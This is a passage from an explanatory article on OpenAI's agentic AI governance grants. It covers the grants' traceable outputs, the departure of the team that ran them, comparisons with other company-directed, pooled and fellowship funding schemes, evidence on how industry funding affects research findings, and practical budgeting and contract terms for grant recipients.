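A paper's date or topic is not enough to show that one of the grants funded it. *ML Research Benchmark* (2024), a study of how well AI agents do AI research and development tasks, came out in October 2024, when the longest of the funded projects should have been finishing, but it thanks Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, for making the research possible. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025), which proposes a framework for testing the safety of agents, closely matches the first of the seven practices, but it credits the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, an American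 military research agency, and an AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences.

The 2025 AI Agent Index also has findings relevant to most of the seven practices, but it probably did not come from the grants. Staufer and colleagues thank the MATS Research programme, which paid stipends to two of them, and do not mention OpenAI among their supporters. This is good but not conclusive evidence, because they don't describe how the other authors were paid.

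Even a statement that thanks OpenAI may refer to something other than these grants. The Superalignment programme was taking applications around the same time, and the two were easy to confuse. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is paying researchers to stop superintelligent AI from going rogue* presented the agentic AI grants as part of the Superalignment grants. UMBC correctly listed them as separate programmes with separate deadlines.

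If a 2025 paper on identifying agents acknowledges funding from OpenAI without naming a programme, the size of the award might show whether it was a Superalignment grant or an agentic AI grant. Superalignment grants were meant to range from $100,000 to $2 million, and the smallest in the nonprofit's 2024 return was $102,000. If the author's CV lists a $60,000 award from OpenAI in March 2024, that is too small for a standard Superalignment grant but would fit the agentic AI programme. An award of $300,000 would be too large for the agentic AI programme. The smaller award could still have come from a third OpenAI scheme, so the name of the programme remains the best evidence. An acknowledgement of API credits alone is weaker evidence, because researchers can get credits from OpenAI in other ways.

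A paper may have had a grant even if it doesn't mention one. The call did not require recipients to publish their work or name their funder, though the grant agreements may have. Some projects may have produced only software or a private memo to OpenAI. Others may have failed, and researchers seldom write up failed projects with full acknowledgments.

By this standard, none of the four papers above counts as a result of the grants, and no recipient can be named with confidence. The grants may still have produced results, but these would be hard to find, because funding statements are scattered across thousands of papers and a recipient might have announced the award only on a CV or in a department newsletter.

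### What happened to the team

The white paper came from OpenAI's Policy Research team, which Shavit compared to a think tank inside a larger organisation. By the time of the talk, Shavit had moved to a policy planning team in the company's global affairs department.

Miles Brundage, one of the paper's three lead authors, had led Policy Research and then a successor team, AGI Readiness. He left OpenAI in October 2024, and the company broke up AGI Readiness. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that the economic research group under Pamela Mishkin, another of the paper's authors, would move under OpenAI's new chief economist. The remaining staff would join other teams, and some projects would go to a new Mission Alignment team. He did not say which projects, so we don't know whether anyone took over the grants.

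An eight-month project that started on the notification date would have ended in early October, the same month the team that wanted the research was breaking up. Most research projects also run late, so some recipients may have finished when the people who had commissioned their work could no longer use it.

Brundage gave several reasons for leaving OpenAI: its constraints on publishing had become too much, there was no time for some research that seemed important, and Brundage wanted to be less biased. Brundage also thought people were right to question policy ideas from industry because of the financial conflicts of interest. None of these reasons was a complaint about the grants. Brundage was proud of the teams' published work, including the work on AI agents, and still recommended OpenAI as a place to work.

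Campbell left soon afterwards, after almost three and a half years at OpenAI. In a farewell message, Campbell mentioned working on the governance of agentic systems and was glad that the company had supported such neglected policy research. But with Brundage gone and the AGI Readiness team dissolved, Campbell no longer saw a place for that work at OpenAI. If Campbell did run the grant programme, OpenAI lost the person who probably knew most about the recipients and what they had promised to deliver.

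In February 2025 OpenAI published an update on its safety commitments that named other funding programmes but not this one. A small programme that had closed a year earlier could easily be left out of a short summary, so the omission is weak evidence that the company no longer thought the grants worth mentioning. The departures are also weak evidence that the programme failed, because researchers who already had their money could finish and publish without OpenAI's help. Their work could also have influenced OpenAI's products without the public knowing, for example if an engineer working on Operator's confirmation screens had read a draft.

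## Company-directed grants as a way to fund outside research

The agentic AI grants were lab-directed grants, in which an AI company sets the research questions and selects the outside researchers it funds. OpenAI has run several such programmes since. It also supports outside research in ways that look similar but give it less control. These arrangements can differ in who sets the research question, selects the recipients, pays, and controls publication.

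In a company-directed grant, the company sets the question, selects the recipients and pays at least part of the cost. Some grants also let the company hold papers back, which makes the researchers closer to being its consultants. Under others, the researchers can publish whatever they find, so the company influences what they study but cannot suppress the results.

In a pooled fund, several backers pay and a separate body chooses the recipients. A fellowship supports a person for a fixed period, and a company that also supplies the mentors can keep shaping the research question after the award. A company that gives away API credits or a subscription usually doesn't set a research question, and it may check only that the recipient is eligible.

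In *Broadening access to AI for scientists* (November 2026), OpenAI announced 50,000 new "grants" for academics, but the name can mislead. Each one gives a researcher and up to two collaborators free ChatGPT Plus. OpenAI hands them out first come, first served, so they are gifts of access.

### How the programmes compare

OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, from the same winter as the agentic AI grants, offered $10 million in partnership with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote that at least half the money came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic venture. If so, OpenAI paid for at most half of the programme. It still directed the grants, because it set the research questions and ran the applications.

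The mental health grants are a clearer case. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) offered up to $2 million. The company wanted results that could inform its safety work, and its own panel chose the winners. The application page (OpenAI, 2025) set each award at $5,000 to $100,000. OpenAI received more than 1,000 applications. At $100,000 each, the full $2 million would have funded 20 projects, fewer than 2% of those proposed. OpenAI notified the winners but did not name them on the programme's page.

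OpenAI named the 14 winners of its industrial policy grants in August 2026. They share $1 million, an average of about $71,000 each, plus up to $1 million in API credits. OpenAI chose them from more than 400 applicants and expects results in 2027, after six months of work. The winners include the American Enterprise Institute and the Progressive Policy Institute, and Chalfant (2026), in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*, describes the American recipients as coming from across the political spectrum. But OpenAI had narrowed the subject by requiring applicants to develop, evaluate or challenge one or more of its own policy proposals, according to its *Industrial Policy Grants* (2026).

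The largest of these recent programmes, announced in *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026), offers $5 million in total and up to $1 million for each project. OpenAI's criteria include whether a project can produce trustworthy findings, whether or not they favour AI companies, and how well it complements the company's internal research. Studies involving ChatGPT may get preference. Every recipient must give OpenAI a final report. OpenAI strongly encourages publication but does not require it, so a finding that matters to parents could be reported only to the company.

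OpenAI Group PBC, OpenAI's commercial arm, pays for both the teen and the mental health grants. This fits the earlier inference that a company, not the nonprofit, paid for the agentic AI grants.

The OpenAI Safety Fellowship runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing support and mentors from OpenAI, which expects each of them to produce a paper, dataset or other substantial output (OpenAI, 2026). Agentic oversight is one of the priority areas. Because the company selects the fellows, it has much the same control as it would over a grant, but it also has regular contact with the researchers.

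OpenAI has much less control over the $7.5 million it gave to The Alignment Project, a pooled fund that the UK AI Security Institute created. The gift was worth about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of the fund's total of just over £27 million. Projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million. OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money would not influence the existing selection process and would pay for more of the proposals that experts had already reviewed.

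AI companies and charitable donors back the AI Safety Fund, which has funded work much closer to the white paper's subject. Its *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (2024) offered up to $500,000 for projects of up to a year on identifying agents and testing their safety, and listed the white paper as relevant reading. The fund describes itself as independent of its backers and promised that holding critical views of them would not disqualify applicants.

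In October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation put together $15 million for mathematicians who evaluate AI-produced research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). Whether this counts as a pooled fund depends on who chooses the mathematicians, not just on having several backers.

### The case for lab-directed grants

A company that runs a product often knows which questions the product raises before outsiders do. For the mental health grants, OpenAI suggested studying whether its safeguards work for slang and for languages with little training data. Few outsiders would know where those safeguards are weakest. The company can also act on the findings, since it controls the product.

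But a company also knows which questions could embarrass it. It can publish the useful ones without choosing who answers them, as happened when the AI Safety Fund used the white paper. Companies also don't always explain how they will use the answers. Waters (2026), in *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research*, noted that OpenAI had given no details of how fellows' findings would affect its product decisions.

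Small awards can also be quick. OpenAI promised Superalignment applicants a reply within four weeks of the deadline, and planned to notify the mental health winners within 27 days of theirs. This speed is valuable when a product changes every few months. But the fast schedule gave mental health applicants less than three weeks to write a proposal, which is little time for someone who needs to find a clinic to work with.

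People without an institution can sometimes apply, too. OpenAI accepted significant experience in place of an affiliation for the mental health grants, and the Superalignment grants required no experience in alignment research. This is an advantage over funders that only pay universities, though the AI Safety Fund was also open to independent researchers. Individuals who are eligible may still not have a good chance of getting a grant. All 14 industrial policy projects belong to organisations, and an independent researcher who wants to study teenagers must first find somebody to review the ethics of the study.

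### The case against, and some replies

The most serious objection is that the company chooses what gets studied. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company funds researchers whose methods or views already suit it and then leaves them alone. Its example is drug companies that funded scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective. Some of those scientists became prominent because of the funding, and nobody had to fake a result. In the same way, OpenAI could fund excellent studies of approval screens for years while nobody studied who should pay when the screens fail, a question missing from its 2023 call.

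OpenAI can reply that it invites disagreement. Its industrial policy call asked for work that would challenge its proposals, although a researcher with a rival proposal still had to start from OpenAI's. A better reply is that other funders exist. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found that companies funded about 10% of papers at ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022, while public and non-profit bodies funded 51%. But that reply is weaker for research on one company's product, because other funders cannot supply the company's data.

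A researcher whose salary ends with a grant may also soften a conclusion, without being asked, in the hope of getting another. OpenAI's independence criterion for the teen grants is meant to help with this, but the panel applies it before there are any findings to soften. SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026) welcomes the criterion but calls the timing awkward, since OpenAI had announced ChatGPT for Teens three weeks before it opened the applications. In OpenAI's defence, a company that stopped funding its critics would lose the credibility it was paying for, but only if the public knew who the recipients were and what they had found.

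Short projects are poorly suited to some questions. OpenAI wants an update on the teen projects in the first quarter of 2027, at most four and a half months after its deadline for notifying the winners. By then a team could have surveyed teenagers about how they use ChatGPT, but it could not know how that use affects them as adults. The remedy is to choose questions that can be answered in the time available. Applicants for the teen grants proposed their own completion dates, so a longer study was possible.

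Finally, a programme can end when its staff leave, as may have happened with the agentic AI grants. OpenAI announced its Safety Fellowship hours after The New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved its superalignment and AGI-readiness teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026). Recipients who have already been paid can still finish their work. A pooled fund is less exposed to upheaval at any one backer, although a government can also change its priorities.

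### Does funding sway findings?

The best evidence comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, compared industry-sponsored drug and device studies with those that had other sponsors. Industry-sponsored studies were more likely to find that the sponsor's product worked, with a risk ratio of 1.27 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 of 100 other studies favoured the product, about 64 of 100 industry-sponsored ones would. For favourable overall conclusions the ratio was 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51), though Cochrane rated this evidence as low quality.

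The conclusions of industry-sponsored studies also agreed with their results less often (ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98). For harms, the ratio was 1.37, but the interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so there may be no difference. The usual checks for poor methods did not explain the favourable results. Industry-sponsored studies did better on blinding, which keeps people from knowing who received the treatment. Companies may sponsor trials they expect to succeed, which would produce part of the gap without any distortion of the results.

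Later trials show a similar pattern. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials that industry funded alone and in 80% of those with mixed funding. A second funder may reduce bias, but the gap could also arise because companies choose to be the sole funder of trials they expect to succeed. The trials were all highly cited, so the figures may not apply to trials in general.

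Cochrane's ratios do not apply directly to AI grants. A drug company's trial usually tests whether its product works, and the company may run the trial itself. A researcher who compares three designs for an approval request is unlikely to find anything that OpenAI would mind. The teen grants are much more like a drug trial, because OpenAI could lose users and face regulation if a study found that ChatGPT harms teenagers.

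In AI research, there is more evidence about how common company funding is than about how it affects the work. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) examined computer science faculty at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 149 whose funding could be established, 52% had received money directly from large technology companies. The share was 58% both among those who had published on AI ethics (19 of 33 people) and among everyone working on AI, so the figures don't show that companies singled out their potential critics. The study also leaves out 118 people whose funding is unknown, covers only four elite universities, and does not test whether the money changed anyone's findings.

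Gnewuch and Ruas did not test that either. They found that company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none. Companies may, however, fund researchers who would have been widely cited anyway. Company-funded papers also drew on a slightly narrower range of fields, with 77% of their citations going to the ten most-cited fields, compared with 75% for papers with other funding and 72% for papers with none.

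Social media research is probably a closer match for research on AI products, because companies hold the data in both fields. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in Science, Nature, PNAS and related journals. It found that 49% had ties to industry, through funding, collaboration or employment, that their authors should have disclosed, but that a reader could identify such ties in only 20%. Papers with ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms behave. Industrial selection could produce this pattern, but so could researchers with those interests seeking out the companies, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot tell which came first. Because they compared topics, their result is a reason to worry about which questions get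 funded, but it provides little evidence about whether the answers are wrong.

### A budget for one researcher

The 2023 grants ranged from $10,000 to $100,000 and lasted three to eight months, so the amount of work they could fund varied widely. Suppose an independent researcher in the United States needs $7,000 a month before tax, sets aside 30% of that for tax, and spends $1,000 a month on computing. These are round figures, and the tax depends on where the researcher lives and how the tax authorities treat the grant.

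| | 3 months | 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| Pay before tax | $21,000 | $56,000 |
| Tax set aside | $6,300 | $16,800 |
| Take-home pay | $14,700 | $39,200 |
| Computing | $3,000 | $8,000 |
| Total cost (pay before tax plus computing) | $24,000 | $64,000 |
| Balance with a $10,000 grant | −$14,000 | −$54,000 |
| Balance with a $100,000 grant | +$76,000 | +$36,000 |

On these assumptions, a $10,000 grant would not support anyone for three months. After computing costs, it would leave $7,000, or about $1,630 a month after tax. Over eight months, it would leave $175 a month after tax. The grant could work for a professor who already has a salary and needs to pay participants in an experiment, or for one month of concentrated work. API credits would help only with computing costs.

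With $100,000, one person could work for the full eight months and still have $36,000 for participants, travel or a part-time assistant. The grant would not also cover heavy computing for that long. MATS (2026), an AI safety fellowship programme, offers fellows $8,000 a month for computing on top of a $5,000 monthly stipend, housing and meals. With computing at that rate, the eight-month project would cost $120,000, or $20,000 more than the largest grant. The three-month version would cost $45,000.

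### Terms to check before accepting

Researchers should get a written guarantee that they can publish their results, including unfavourable ones. OpenAI's encouragement to publish the teen research is welcome, but it doesn't give recipients a contractual right to publish, and they may have to sign a grant agreement with further terms. The AI Safety Fund gave applicants a template agreement and asked them to confirm that they could sign it. Anyone applying elsewhere should ask to see the agreement before turning down other funding.

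Company review can be reasonable if it has limits. For example, the company could have 30 days to point out factual errors, security risks or confidential data, with no power to stop publication after that. Its review of the study's design also needs limits. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recount that Meta had to approve every experimental design in its collaboration with academics on the 2020 American election, and that the independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission".

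Disclosure should cover more than cash. A checklist in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes past funding, free computing or model access, jobs, investments and family ties, whether or not the researchers think these affected the work. The duty to disclose also continues after a grant ends, since Nature asks for ties from the previous three years, PNAS four and Science five. Somebody who took OpenAI's money in March 2024 may still have to declare it in a Science paper in early 2029.

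If a project needs data or special access, the agreement should specify what the company will provide and by when. Researchers in Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Meta, waited almost two years for their data, far longer than an eight-month grant would have lasted. OpenAI's safety fellows get no access to its internal systems. Companies may also provide less access than they publicly promise. Huo (2026) reports in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said outside safety evaluators would get "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive.

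University researchers may find that a grant doesn't cover their institution's usual overheads, which are indirect costs such as rent and administration. For its mental health grants, OpenAI allows overheads in line with the recipient's own policies, but it caps them at 10% of each teen grant. A $100,000 teen grant with $90,000 of direct costs would therefore include $10,000 for overheads. A university that normally adds 50% to direct costs would expect $45,000, and might refuse the grant or ask the researcher to find the other $35,000.

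It helps to settle at the start whether a grant can be renewed, before any findings can influence the decision. If the company rules out renewal, the researcher can plan for other funding. If renewal remains possible, the agreement should make it depend on finishing the work, and should name someone to take over managing the grant if the researcher's contact at the company leaves.
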